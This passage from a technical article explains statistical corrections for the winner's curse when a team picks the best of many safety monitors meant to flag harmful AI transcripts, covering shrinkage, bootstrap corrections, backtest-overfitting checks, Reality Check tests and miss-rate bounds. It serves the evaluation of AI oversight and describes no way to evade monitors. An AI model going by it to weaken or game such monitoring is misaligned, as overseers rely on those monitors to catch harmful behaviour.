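Shrinkage handles this better. It works like Chen and Zimmermann's formula for stock predictors, but moves each score towards the average instead of towards zero:

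estimated true rate = average + (1 − L/V) × (measured rate − average).

L is the variance that luck alone would produce. The larger its share of V, the closer the estimate is to the average.

The table applies both corrections to two made-up searches, each with 100 candidates, independent errors and 200 harmful transcripts.

| | 100 seeds of one design | 100 different designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured rate | 80% | 75% |
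| Standard deviation of the measured rates | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Standard deviation from luck alone | 2.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Winner's measured rate | 87% | 90% |
| Winner's rate minus √V × b(N) | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| Winner's rate after shrinkage | 80.8% | 86.1% |

Both corrections remove nearly all of the winner's apparent gain for the seeds, but they give opposite results for the different designs. Deflating by the whole spread puts the winner below an old monitor that detects 80%, so the team would discard it. Shrinkage leaves the winner six points ahead of the old monitor, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

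The number of candidates doesn't appear in the shrinkage formula. A larger search tends to produce a higher winning score, which the formula shrinks by more points. If the average and the two variances are right, a candidate with a measured rate of 90% has the same expected true rate whether it came first or fortieth.

#### Estimating the luck

The table calculates L as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average detection rate. This formula overestimates L when candidates make the same errors, because shared errors don't contribute to the differences between them. A team that has stored every result can instead estimate L from how often candidates disagree. It calculates the squared standard error of the lead for every pair of candidates, as in the comparison with the old monitor, and halves the average. If two of the different designs typically disagree on 30 of the 200 transcripts, luck has a standard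 deviation of 1.9 points rather than 3.1, and the winner's estimate rises to 88.5%.

Shrinkage can't remove an error that all the candidates share, such as the boost from an unusually easy batch of attacks. That error has much less effect on the winner's lead over the old monitor when both are scored on the same transcripts.

Shrinkage also works badly when the average describes the wrong group. Suppose a log contains 95 weak prompts and five good probes. The formula would shrink the probes towards the prompts' average, as if they were unusually lucky prompts. It could also undercorrect a choice among the five probes, because the large gap between probes and prompts inflates V and so understates the role of luck. Shrinking each seed towards the average for its own design, then shrinking the designs towards each other, works better.

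### Resampling the transcripts

A team with every candidate's result on every transcript can instead simulate the selection. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for public leaderboards of language models. They call the inflation of the top score the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

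Their m-out-of-N bootstrap repeatedly draws a smaller sample from the benchmark and measures how much the winner of each sample gained from luck. In the method's name, N is the number of tasks; below, n stands for the number of tasks or harmful transcripts. For monitors, the procedure would be:

1. Make a table with one row per harmful transcript and one column per candidate, and calculate each candidate's detection rate.
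2. Set m to n^0.9, rounded down. For 200 transcripts, m is 117.
3. Draw m rows at random, putting each back after drawing it. Each row keeps every candidate's result on that transcript, so the overlap between their errors stays intact.
4. Find the candidate with the highest rate in this sample, and subtract its rate on the full table from its rate in the sample.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times and average the differences.
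6. Multiply the average by √(m/n), because smaller samples are noisier than the full set.
7. Subtract the result from the winner's measured rate.

An ordinary bootstrap, which draws n rows each time, underestimates the inflation because the original winner's lucky lead carries over into every resample. The winner therefore comes first too often, as if its lead were real. Drawing fewer than n rows adds noise, so accidental leads matter less. Xu and colleagues prove that, for large n, their correction removes the main part of the bias when candidates fall into groups of exactly equal quality with clear gaps between the groups.

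#### Results on language-model leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software issues. In a snapshot from February 2026 with 173 systems, two tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. During 2025, the top score rose 13 times, and seven of the increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

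If the 173 systems had been equally good with independent errors, the expected inflation would have been about 4.9 points. The actual correction is much smaller because many systems were clearly worse than the leaders and the systems often failed on the same issues. A monitor team that knows only N and the standard error could overcorrect by a similar factor.

The same resamples also show that the ranking is uncertain. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of resamples, and the third-place system in 26%. A monitor team with a result like this could reasonably choose among the top three by cost or speed.

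To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random 200 times. They chose the winner and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the winner on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks increases the inflation by about 40%.

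The improvement varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On a 50-task set that tests whether models follow instructions, it fell from 7.8 to 3.2 points, so a large part of the inflation remained. On two benchmarks, where one system was clearly ahead, the correction slightly increased the error because there was little inflation to remove.

Xu and colleagues also compared several corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every system's true score. Figures are in percentage points.

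| Correction | Average error of the winner's score | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage removed only about a fifth of the bias. A likely reason is that a single distribution was fitted to all 173 systems, whose abilities varied greatly. This spread made luck look unimportant, even though luck decided the order of the closely matched leaders. A team should therefore group similar candidates before using shrinkage. Hu and Tang had better results with it when correcting prompt searches, so this result doesn't show that shrinkage generally works poorly.

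Correcting the bias reduced the typical error much less, by about a fifth at best, because the score still depends on which tasks were randomly sampled for the benchmark.

#### Choosing the sample size

The choice of m matters most when the candidates are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal and their errors are independent, the correction removes a fraction √(n/(n + m)) of the inflation on average. With n = 200 transcripts and m = 117, this fraction is 79%. In the example of 100 equal candidates, the bootstrap would subtract 5.7 of the 7.2 points of inflation and leave 1.5. An ordinary bootstrap (m = 200) would remove 71%, and m = 14 (the square root of 200, rounded down) would remove 97%.

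Xu and colleagues' simulations agree with this formula. For two models with true scores half a point apart on 500 tasks, the formula predicts that the default m would remove 81% of the inflation, and the correction removed 82% in the simulations.

But very small samples hide real differences. When Xu and colleagues gave one of the two models a true lead of 10 points, selection inflated its score by less than 0.01 points. The default setting still subtracted 0.18 points, and a much smaller m (500^0.6, or 41) subtracted 0.82 points.

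For candidates that were close but not identical, any exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 gave nearly the same accuracy. With 100 exactly equal candidates, exponents of about 0.4 to 0.6 were best, and the default of 0.9 had a typical error about 50% higher. A team comparing seeds of one design could therefore use 0.5, and a team comparing varied designs could keep 0.9. Either team should choose the exponent before looking at the results, because the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 points depending on the exponent.

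#### Changes needed for monitors

The method assumes that tasks are independent, but harmful transcripts often come in families of related transcripts. A team with enough families should draw whole families instead of single transcripts. When Xu and colleagues allowed for related tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the correction hardly changed. On a benchmark of telephone-support tasks, the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. However, that benchmark had only three groups, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

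If the team also chose each threshold using the data it is resampling, it should resample the harmless transcripts and recalculate each threshold in every round. Otherwise, the correction doesn't account for chance variation in the thresholds. The proof covers scores that are averages over tasks, such as a detection rate at a fixed threshold. It doesn't extend directly to AUROC or to detection rates with recalculated thresholds.

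The table must include every candidate that could have won. Resampling only the five finalists would correct for the choice among those five, but not for the luck that made them finalists.

### Scoring the selection procedure

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, also study the winner's curse, but their method, SIREN, estimates how well a rule for choosing among candidates performs on new data, rather than how good the one winner is. They developed it for searches over prompts and programs that use language models.

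SIREN starts after the search has ended and needs a pool of examples that the search didn't use. It works as follows:

1. Fix the shortlist of candidates.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Score the candidates on one half and give higher-scoring ones more weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of their scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

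One half sets the weights and the other measures performance, so a lucky score in the first half doesn't carry over into the second. Zhang and colleagues also give a method for calculating confidence intervals without repeating the search.

In one simulation, every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and was scored on 500 items. The best of three candidates scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. Both overestimates are about four fifths of what the formula for independent errors gives, as expected when some items are harder for every candidate. SIREN's average error was never more than 0.3 points.

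Unequal searches also distorted comparisons in the simulation. When one system had 50 candidates and the other had three, the system with 50 had the higher winning score 94% of the time, although neither system was better. A monitor team that compared the best of 50 probes with the best of three prompts could wrongly conclude that probes work better.

The evidence from real searches is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven language models on mathematics and law questions, in 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget. In their main tables, the winner's ordinary score is up to 3.1 points too high on average for a given subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate is within 0.2 points. But both errors are measured against the performance of SIREN's own selection rule, which spreads its weight across the whole shortlist. When they compared each method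 with the fresh-data performance of the rule it was meant to measure, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the ordinary winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each method was also right in 165 of the 176 combinations about whether tuning had helped.

Most of the gap in the main tables therefore comes from the difference between deploying the best candidate and deploying one drawn at random from a weighted list. Luck contributed little because the shortlists had only six or ten candidates and the pools had more than 1,000 questions.

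The weights in these experiments were almost equal because each candidate's weight was proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and scores were between 0 and 1. If one monitor detects 90% of harmful transcripts and nine others detect 80%, the best gets 11% of the weight and SIREN's estimate is about 81%. That would mislead a team that plans to deploy the 90% monitor.

A team could put all the weight on the best candidate in each split, which is closer to what it will actually do, but it would then be estimating the performance of a winner chosen with half the data. The confidence intervals also become less reliable. In another simulation, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time when two candidates were close, because the winner kept changing between splits. With gradual weights, they contained it 94% to 96% of the time.

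### Which correction fits which records

The right correction depends mainly on what the team kept during the search.

| Records available | Correction |
|---|---|
| The winner's score and the number of candidates | Subtract b(N) standard errors, as a cautious estimate |
| Every candidate's score | Shrink the winner towards the average for similar candidates |
| Every candidate's result on every transcript | Use the m-out-of-N bootstrap |
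| An incomplete log, or designs built from earlier winners | Score the chosen monitor on a fresh test set |

If the team has only the winner's score and the number of candidates, it can't tell how much the errors overlapped or how much the designs really differed, so its estimate will usually be too pessimistic. Even so, if the winner still scores higher than the old monitor after the team subtracts b(N) standard errors from its score, the winner is probably better.

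None of these corrections works reliably after heavy adaptive reuse. The majority vote of coin-tossing monitors, for example, had a badly inflated score, but adding it to the log as one more trial barely changes b(N). The bootstrap also treats the list of candidates as fixed, so it can't reproduce how the team built the vote from earlier scores.

Scoring the winner on a fresh test set requires no log, estimate of V or choice of m, but it isn't always more precise. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the corrected score was typically off by 1.55 points, whereas a new test with the same number of tasks would have a standard error of about 1.9. A team with only 50 fresh harmful transcripts should report the corrected score and use the fresh transcripts just to check for a large error. If the team can obtain as many new harmful transcripts as its selection set contains, scoring the winner on them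 is simpler and doesn't depend on how the team searched.

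## Testing the search with the full table of scores

The m-out-of-N bootstrap uses a table with a row for each harmful transcript and a column for each candidate. If the team adds a column for the old monitor, it can also use the table to check whether picking the top scorer was a good way to choose among the candidates, and whether the winner really beats the old monitor. A search can pass one check and fail the other. The methods come from finance and economics, and nobody appears to have tried them on safety monitors.

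### Choosing on one half, ranking on the other

If choosing by score works, the top scorer on one half of the transcripts should also do well on the other half. A single split could mislead by chance, so Bailey and López de Prado, with two co-authors, repeat the exercise over many splits. Their method, which Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, would work like this for monitors:

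1. Divide the rows into an even number of blocks of about the same size.
2. List every way of taking half of the blocks.
3. For each of these divisions, find the candidate with the highest detection rate on the chosen half.
4. Rank that candidate among all the candidates on the other half.
5. Calculate the share of divisions in which it ranks below the median. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO).

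In step 4, Bailey and colleagues count ranks from the worst candidate upwards and divide by N + 1, which gives a number ω between 0 and 1. They plot the logit, ln(ω/(1 − ω)), for every division of the data. A negative logit means the winner on one half fell below the median on the other.

Suppose a team has three monitors and four attack families, A to D, with 50 harmful transcripts in each. The monitors catch these numbers:

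| Monitor | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 46 | 40 | 43 | 41 | 170 |
| Q | 41 | 44 | 40 | 41 | 166 |
| R | 37 | 38 | 39 | 44 | 158 |

If each family is one block, there are six divisions.

| Chosen on | Winner there | Its score on the other 100 | Its rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | P, with 86 | 84 | First |
| C and D | P, with 84 | 86 | First |
| A and C | P, with 89 | 81 | Last |
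| B and D | Q, with 85 | 81 | Second |
| A and D | P, with 87 | 83 | Second |
| B and C | Q, with 84 | 82 | Second |

The winner fell below the median once in six divisions, so PBO is 17%. Three monitors are too few for a real test, because the one ranked second is the median. If the team counted the winner's three second places as failures, PBO would be 67%. Bailey and colleagues advise using far more than ten candidates if a PBO of 10% would matter to the decision.

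Across the same six divisions, the chosen monitor caught an average of 82.8% of the transcripts in the other half, while a monitor picked at random would have caught 82.3%. Choosing by score on 100 transcripts therefore gained half a percentage point. Bailey and colleagues also compare the chosen strategy with a random one, but they compare the whole distributions instead of the averages.

#### How many blocks, and which

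Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks in most cases, which gives 12,870 divisions (their paper misprints this as 12,780). They calculate that PBO then has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. This treats the divisions as independent observations, but they all reuse the same 16 blocks, so the real uncertainty is much larger. With just two candidates, PBO is roughly the two-sided p-value of a test for a difference between them. If the candidates are equally good, PBO is therefore about as likely to be 5% as 95%, however many divisions the team computes.

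In finance, each block is a continuous stretch of time, such as a quarter, which keeps daily and monthly patterns intact. A monitor team should build its blocks from whole attack families or sources, so that closely related transcripts don't end up in both halves. A team with 50 families can put about three in each of 16 blocks. A team with eight can use each family as a block, which gives 70 ways to split the blocks into halves. fynance's *pbo* function cuts the rows into consecutive blocks, so anyone using it on transcripts has to sort them by family first. The function gives tied candidates the average of their ranks, which helps because detection rates on small blocks often tie.

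In each division, the choice is based on only half of the transcripts, whereas the team used all of them. PBO therefore somewhat understates how reliable the team's choice was.

#### Results on simulated strategies

The method can distinguish between two backtests whose best rules have similar Sharpe ratios. For their 8,800 monthly trading rules on random prices, Bailey and colleagues found a best Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and a PBO of 55%. They then generated new prices with a real seasonal effect by raising returns slightly in the first five days of each month. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and PBO fell to 13%.

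In another set of simulations, 99 of 100 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of zero and one had a ratio of 2. PBO was between 10% and 20% with 1,000 days of data, and at most 4% with 2,000 days. When all 100 strategies had a ratio of zero, PBO was close to 100%.

That last result could mislead a monitor team, because 100 equally good monitors should give a PBO of about 50% on average. In the simulation, Bailey and colleagues adjusted each strategy's returns so that its Sharpe ratio over the full period was exactly zero. A strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other. Transcript scores aren't constrained this way, so if the blocks are independent, a lucky score on one half doesn't make a low score on the other half more likely, and the chosen monitor lands above or below the median about equally often.

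### When PBO misleads

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if PBO is above 5%. This would be a bad rule for monitors. If a team trains 100 seeds of one design and all of them truly detect 90% of harmful transcripts, PBO will be somewhere around 50%, because chance determines which seed scores best. But if the old monitor detects 80%, any of the seeds would improve detection by ten percentage points. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that PBO can be high when all the strategies are skilful and none is clearly better than the rest. In that case, the team can choose the seed that is cheapest to run or most stable.

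A low PBO can be just as misleading. If the old monitor detects 80% of harmful transcripts, one new design detects 70%, and the other 99 detect about 50%, the best new design will rank first on nearly every half of the data and again on the other half. PBO will then be close to zero, even though that design is worse than the old monitor.

The result also depends on which losing candidates are in the table. Suppose the team adds 100 hopeless prompts to its 100 equal seeds. The winner on any half of the data will be a seed, and all the seeds rank in the top half of the 200 candidates, so PBO drops from about 50% to zero even though the choice among seeds is still random. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding candidates that are bound to fail, and against leaving out failures that the researcher really did test. A team that tried some terrible prompts in good faith will find it hard to follow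 both warnings. It can avoid the problem by calculating PBO separately for each group of similar designs.

For automated searches, they recommend including only the final result of each search. This makes sense if the earlier versions were never serious contenders. But it can't undo adaptive reuse, because a search that used all the transcripts has already fitted its final candidate to both halves of every division. The majority vote of 1,000 coin-tossing monitors scored 81% on its 400 transcripts. It would rank first on both halves of practically every division, giving a PBO of zero even though it has no skill.

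PBO should also not guide the search. A team that keeps changing its set of candidates until PBO looks good is overfitting to PBO too, which Bailey and colleagues call a "gross misuse" of the method.

The same divisions also give a more useful figure for monitors, which is how often the chosen monitor scores below the old one on the other half. Bailey and colleagues calculate the equivalent for trading strategies, which is how often the chosen strategy loses money on the other half. Suppose the old monitor caught 40 transcripts in each of the four families above, or 80 in every half. The chosen monitor beat the old one in all six divisions, including the one where the chosen monitor ranked last among the three candidates. This is only a rough check, since the divisions overlap and the smallest lead was a single transcript.

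### Correcting the p-value

To find out whether the winner beats the old monitor, the team needs a significance test that accounts for the search. In the example of 100 equal candidates, the winner scored 87% and the old monitor 80%. Without a correction for the search, the one-sided p-value for that difference is about 0.007, which most researchers would call strong evidence.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, which gives about 0.7. The true probability that at least one candidate reaches 87% by luck is close to 0.5 if the candidates' errors are independent. Bonferroni overstates it by adding up the individual chances, which counts a search twice if two candidates reach 87%. The overcount almost disappears for small p-values. Here it doesn't change the conclusion that the result is no evidence of improvement, because luck alone would produce such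 a result in about half of all searches.

Holm's method and false discovery rate control set less strict thresholds for the candidates ranked after the best one. Suppose five candidates have the p-values below and the team accepts a 5% error rate.

| Candidate | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
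| 3 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/5 and accepts only the first candidate. Holm compares the smallest p-value with the same limit. If that candidate passes, four are left, so Holm compares the next smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the one after that with 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Holm accepts the first three candidates. It also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer Bonferroni.

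The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the accepted candidates. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that candidate and all those with smaller p-values. Here it accepts the first four. The original proof assumes independent p-values. Romano and Wolf (2005) note in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* that later work extended the proof to some kinds of dependence, but not all.

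Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable for a team that wants a shortlist for further testing, since one bad candidate among 20 does little harm. A team that will deploy a single monitor should control the family-wise error rate instead. If it accepts 20 candidates at a false discovery rate of 5%, it should expect about one of them to be no better than the old monitor, and that could be the one it deploys. Holm's method has no advantage over Bonferroni's for testing the winner, because both apply the same limit to the smallest p-value.

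#### The loss of power

These corrections can easily reject a real improvement. If the old monitor is known to catch 80% of harmful transcripts, a single candidate must catch at least 170 of 200 to be significantly better at the 5% level. A monitor with a true rate of 87% would reach that threshold about 83% of the time. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 179, which the same monitor would reach only about 17% of the time. So if the team's winner fails the corrected test, the team learns very little about whether it is better than the old monitor.

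More transcripts help a lot. With 800, the 87% monitor would pass the corrected test about 97% of the time. A sealed test set of 200 would also restore the easier requirement of 170, because the team would test only one candidate on it. The correction is most useful when fresh harmful transcripts are unavailable or when a reviewer has only the developers' table.

### Resampling whole rows

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible pattern of dependence between candidates. If all 100 candidates were copies of one monitor, the team would effectively have run one test, but Bonferroni would still multiply the p-value by 100. The team can avoid this by using the table of scores to estimate the dependence between candidates.

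White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a test that uses it. Data snooping is the econometricians' term for using the same data repeatedly to choose or test models. The Reality Check tests the hypothesis that the best of many models is no better than a benchmark. White designed it mainly for time series but writes that it also applies to held-out data, for example to test whether a neural network chosen on such data beats a simpler model. For monitors, the benchmark is the old monitor and the steps are:

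1. Calculate each candidate's lead over the old monitor in detection rate, and note the largest lead.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Every row keeps the results of all the candidates and of the old monitor.
3. Calculate each candidate's lead in this sample and subtract its lead in the full table. Record the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
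5. The p-value is the share of recorded differences that are at least as large as the winner's actual lead.

The subtraction in step 3 removes any real advantage a candidate has, leaving only the noise in its lead. The recorded values therefore show how large a lead the luckiest candidate would have if none were better than the old monitor. If some transcripts are related, the team should draw whole families of them, as with the m-out-of-N bootstrap.

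Drawing whole rows keeps the correlation between candidates without anyone having to estimate it. Suppose 90 of the 100 candidates miss the same difficult transcript. If a sample includes that transcript three times, all 90 scores fall together, as they would on a new selection set with more transcripts of that kind. If the team instead drew a separate set of transcripts for each candidate, the sampling errors would be independent, and the test would treat near copies as independent tries. If all the candidates are exact copies, drawing whole rows changes every column by the same amount in each sample, so the largest difference is the difference for one monitor and the penalty for searching disappears.

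The Reality Check can require a much smaller lead than Bonferroni when the candidates are near copies of one another. Suppose the errors of 100 seeds have a correlation of 0.95 with one another and 0.5 with the old monitor's, and all the monitors have a true detection rate of about 80%. On 200 transcripts, at the 5% level, Bonferroni requires a lead of about 9.3 points and the Reality Check requires about 6.1, so a winner with a seven-point lead would pass only the Reality Check. When the candidates' leads are independent, the two requirements are almost the same.

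White's own example is a search for models that predict the US stock market. He chose three predictors at a time from 29 measures of past prices, which gave 3,654 models, and tested their forecasts on 758 trading days. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Taken alone, that result had a p-value of 0.0036. The Reality Check raised it to 0.204, so luck could easily explain the best model's success.

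The Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 and given the maximum p-value of 1. The 3,654 models overlapped so heavily that they raised the p-value only from 0.0036 to 0.204, about as much as 63 independent models would have. A monitor team can do the same calculation to estimate its effective number of trials without choosing a clustering method, although the estimate will be imprecise if the resampled p-value is very small.

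White also shows how to update the test as a search continues. If every researcher uses the same set of resampled rows, each can add a new model using only the largest lead so far and the largest difference so far in each sample, without seeing the others' results. When a new model doesn't beat the best one so far, the p-value stays the same or rises slightly. In the stock market example the rise was gradual, since most new models resembled earlier ones. Two monitor teams with the same transcripts could combine their searches this way while keeping their designs private.

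#### A century of trading rules

Technical trading rules are rules for buying and selling based on past prices, such as buying when a share price rises above its recent average. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had earlier found that 26 such rules appeared to work on the Dow Jones index of US shares. But traders had experimented with these rules for decades, and the 26 may have been selected through a much larger search that nobody recorded. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1999), Sullivan, Timmermann and White rebuilt a much larger set of rules from which the 26 could have come, applied all of them to 100 years of daily prices, and ran the Reality Check on the full set.

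After the correction, the best rule still beat the benchmark over the years that the earlier study covered, but it did not repeat that performance in the following ten years, 1987 to 1996. The Reality Check had corrected for luck in the search, but it couldn't show that the market would keep behaving the same way.

Monitor teams also rely on searches that other researchers ran. If a team compares three published probe designs on a public benchmark, other researchers may already have discarded dozens of designs for doing badly on it, and a table with three columns leaves those out. The team could follow Sullivan and colleagues and add the obvious variants as extra columns, but most teams would find it easier to test on transcripts that are not public.

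### Hansen's test and the stepwise method

Step 3 of the Reality Check treats every candidate as if it were exactly as good as the old monitor, even the obviously worse ones. A poor candidate can't win the real comparison, but its noise can still produce the largest difference in a sample. If a team adds 900 hopeless prompts to 100 independent candidates, the lead needed for significance on 200 transcripts rises from about 9.3 points to about 11, assuming all the leads are equally noisy. A team that honestly logs many failures would therefore find it harder to confirm a good monitor.

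Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, reduces this problem in two ways. It divides each lead by its standard error, so a candidate with an erratic score no longer determines how large a lead the others need. It also stops treating a candidate as equal to the benchmark once that candidate is far enough behind (about 1.8 standard errors with 200 transcripts), so the 900 hopeless prompts have almost no effect on the p-value. Most monitor searches include some bad ideas, which makes Hansen's test a better choice for them than the original Reality Check.

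Both tests assess only whether the best candidate beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf extended the Reality Check to find as many superior candidates as possible while controlling the family-wise error rate. Their method first calculates the lead over the benchmark that the luckiest candidate might reach by chance, and accepts every candidate with a larger lead. It then removes the accepted candidates, recalculates this threshold for the rest, and repeats until no more pass. The threshold usually falls at each step because fewer candidates remain that could do well by chance. The method improves on the Reality Check just as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni's.

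Romano and Wolf simulated 40 strategies with 100 observations each. In one set of simulations, 20 of the strategies were truly better than the benchmark. The table gives the average number of those 20 that each version of the test found, with a permitted family-wise error rate of 10%.

| Version of the test | All uncorrelated | All correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, raw leads | 3.7 | 8.6 |
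| Stepwise, raw leads | 4.1 | 9.6 |
| One step, leads divided by their standard errors | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Stepwise, leads divided by their standard errors | 7.8 | 13.2 |

In these simulations, dividing by the standard error helped far more than the extra steps did. But when the better strategies also had more variable returns, the stepwise test found 13.7 of the 20 using raw leads and only 10.6 using leads divided by their standard errors.

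Much of the gain in the correlated case probably comes from the strategies' correlation with the benchmark, which makes each strategy's lead less noisy. Romano and Wolf instead attribute the gain to the bootstrap, which captures the dependence between strategies. But when the strategies were correlated in groups with each other and not with the benchmark, the last version of the test found 9.0 strategies, only slightly more than the 7.8 in the uncorrelated case. A monitor team also gets less noisy leads by scoring the old monitor on the same transcripts as the candidates.

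The stepwise method adds nothing for a team that cares only about its top scorer, because the first step decides whether that candidate passes. It is useful when the team wants to know which of several candidates beat the old monitor. Teams don't have to program these tests themselves. The Python library arch has a module for comparing many models, and the module's *References* include the papers by White, Hansen, and Romano and Wolf.

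### Criticism of the tests

White's Reality Check needs only a benchmark and a table of results, the same kind of table that PBO needs. One of White's examples compares trading strategies with no estimated parameters. Bailey and colleagues argue that corrected p-values suit trading rules that come from a regression equation, and that most investment strategies can't be written in that form, but this is unconvincing as an objection to the Reality Check.

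The complaint about power is more serious. White reports that the Reality Check is usually conservative in simulations, so it produces fewer false positives than the stated rate and misses more real improvements. Romano and Wolf concede that family-wise control may be too strict when there are very many hypotheses, and they mention looser alternatives, such as controlling the probability of k or more false positives. These alternatives have the same drawback as the false discovery rate for a team that will deploy just one monitor.

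Another response is to select a set of candidates instead of a single winner, using the model confidence set that Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011. The procedure starts by testing whether all the candidates are equally good. If the test finds a difference, the procedure removes the worst candidate and repeats the test until it finds no difference among the rest. The final set should contain the best candidate with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The procedure doesn't need an old monitor for comparison, so the result can't show that any member of the set is an improvement.

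Aparicio and López de Prado (2018), in *How Hard Is It to Pick the Right Model?*, applied the method to a simple trading problem. They found that it needs a very high signal-to-noise ratio to be usable, and that it is not robust to multiple testing. When the signal is weak, the test can't eliminate bad strategies, so the researcher is left with a long list that may include the good one among many bad ones.

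Monitor searches would often hit the same limit. On 200 harmful transcripts, the gap between two good candidates has a standard error of two or three points, so a confidence set for 100 seeds of one design would probably keep nearly all of them. That would accurately reflect how little the data can distinguish, and it does no harm when the seeds are nearly equal. It would be a problem if the set also kept designs that were five points worse. A team in that position needs more harmful transcripts, because no test can reliably rank candidates that the data can't distinguish.

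## Certifying a maximum miss rate after a search

A new monitor can beat the old one and still miss too many attacks. An operator who wants to drop a second layer of review needs assurance that the new monitor misses no more than, say, 20% or 1% of harmful transcripts. A team can use a sample to put an upper limit on the true miss rate at a given confidence level, though not with certainty. The more candidate monitors the team searched, the more harmful transcripts it needs to support the same limit at the same confidence level.

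### An upper bound for the winner

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is a standard way to set such a limit. It uses the exact binomial distribution, so it also works for small samples and for miss rates near zero. If a monitor misses k of n harmful transcripts, the bound is the miss rate p that solves

P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) = β.

Bin(n, p) is the number of misses in n independent transcripts when the monitor misses each one with probability p. If the true miss rate were above the bound, the chance of k or fewer misses would be less than β. Setting β to 10% gives 90% confidence, meaning that at least 90% of such tests would produce a bound above the true rate. Statistical software can compute the bound as the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

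In the example of 100 equal candidates, the winner missed 26 of 200 harmful transcripts. A monitor with a true miss rate of 16.6% would miss 26 or fewer in 10% of tests, so the 90% upper bound is 16.6%, which is below the winner's true miss rate of 20%. The bound is wrong because it is valid only if the team picked this monitor before seeing any results. The bound is below 20% whenever the winner misses 32 or fewer transcripts. If the candidates' errors are independent, at least one of the 100 will miss that few in more than 99.9% of searches.

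The Bonferroni correction divides β by the number of candidates, which here lowers it from 10% to 0.1%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 21.8% would have only a 0.1% chance of missing 26 or fewer, so the corrected bound is 21.8%, and this bound holds. The correction in effect gives every candidate its own bound, and all 100 bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, so it doesn't matter how the team chose the winner. In this example, the corrected bound would be too low in about 5% of searches, half the 10% the team allowed.

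### Thresholds as a list of tests

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure. The team first fixes a limit α, a permitted error δ and a list of N settings. It also needs certification data, labelled transcripts that played no part in producing the list. It then does the following:

1. For each setting, take as the hypothesis that its true miss rate is above α.
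2. Count the setting's misses k on the n harmful certification transcripts and calculate the p-value, P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k).
3. Certify settings with a method that controls the family-wise error rate. The simplest is to certify those with a p-value of at most δ/N.
4. Deploy any certified setting, or none if the list of certified settings is empty.

With the simple rule in step 3, a setting passes exactly when its corrected Clopper–Pearson bound is no higher than α. The miss-rate guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, so in step 4 the team can pick any of them, including the one with the lowest false positive rate measured on the same data. That measured rate will be biased downward, though, because the team used it to choose the setting.

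Each threshold also counts as a setting, so a team that measures one probe's misses at 1,000 thresholds and picks the highest one that stays under the limit has run 1,000 tests. Dividing δ by 1,000 would be stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same transcripts and the miss rate can only rise as the threshold rises. Fixed sequence testing uses that order by starting with the lowest threshold, which flags the most transcripts, and testing it at the full level δ. If it passes, the team tests the next threshold at the same level, and continues until one fails.

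Here is a made-up probe tested on 200 harmful transcripts, with a 20% limit and 90% confidence.

| Threshold | Misses | p-value | Fixed order (limit 0.10) | Bonferroni (limit 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | below 0.001 | Certified | Certified |
| 0.2 | 19 | below 0.001 | Certified | Certified |
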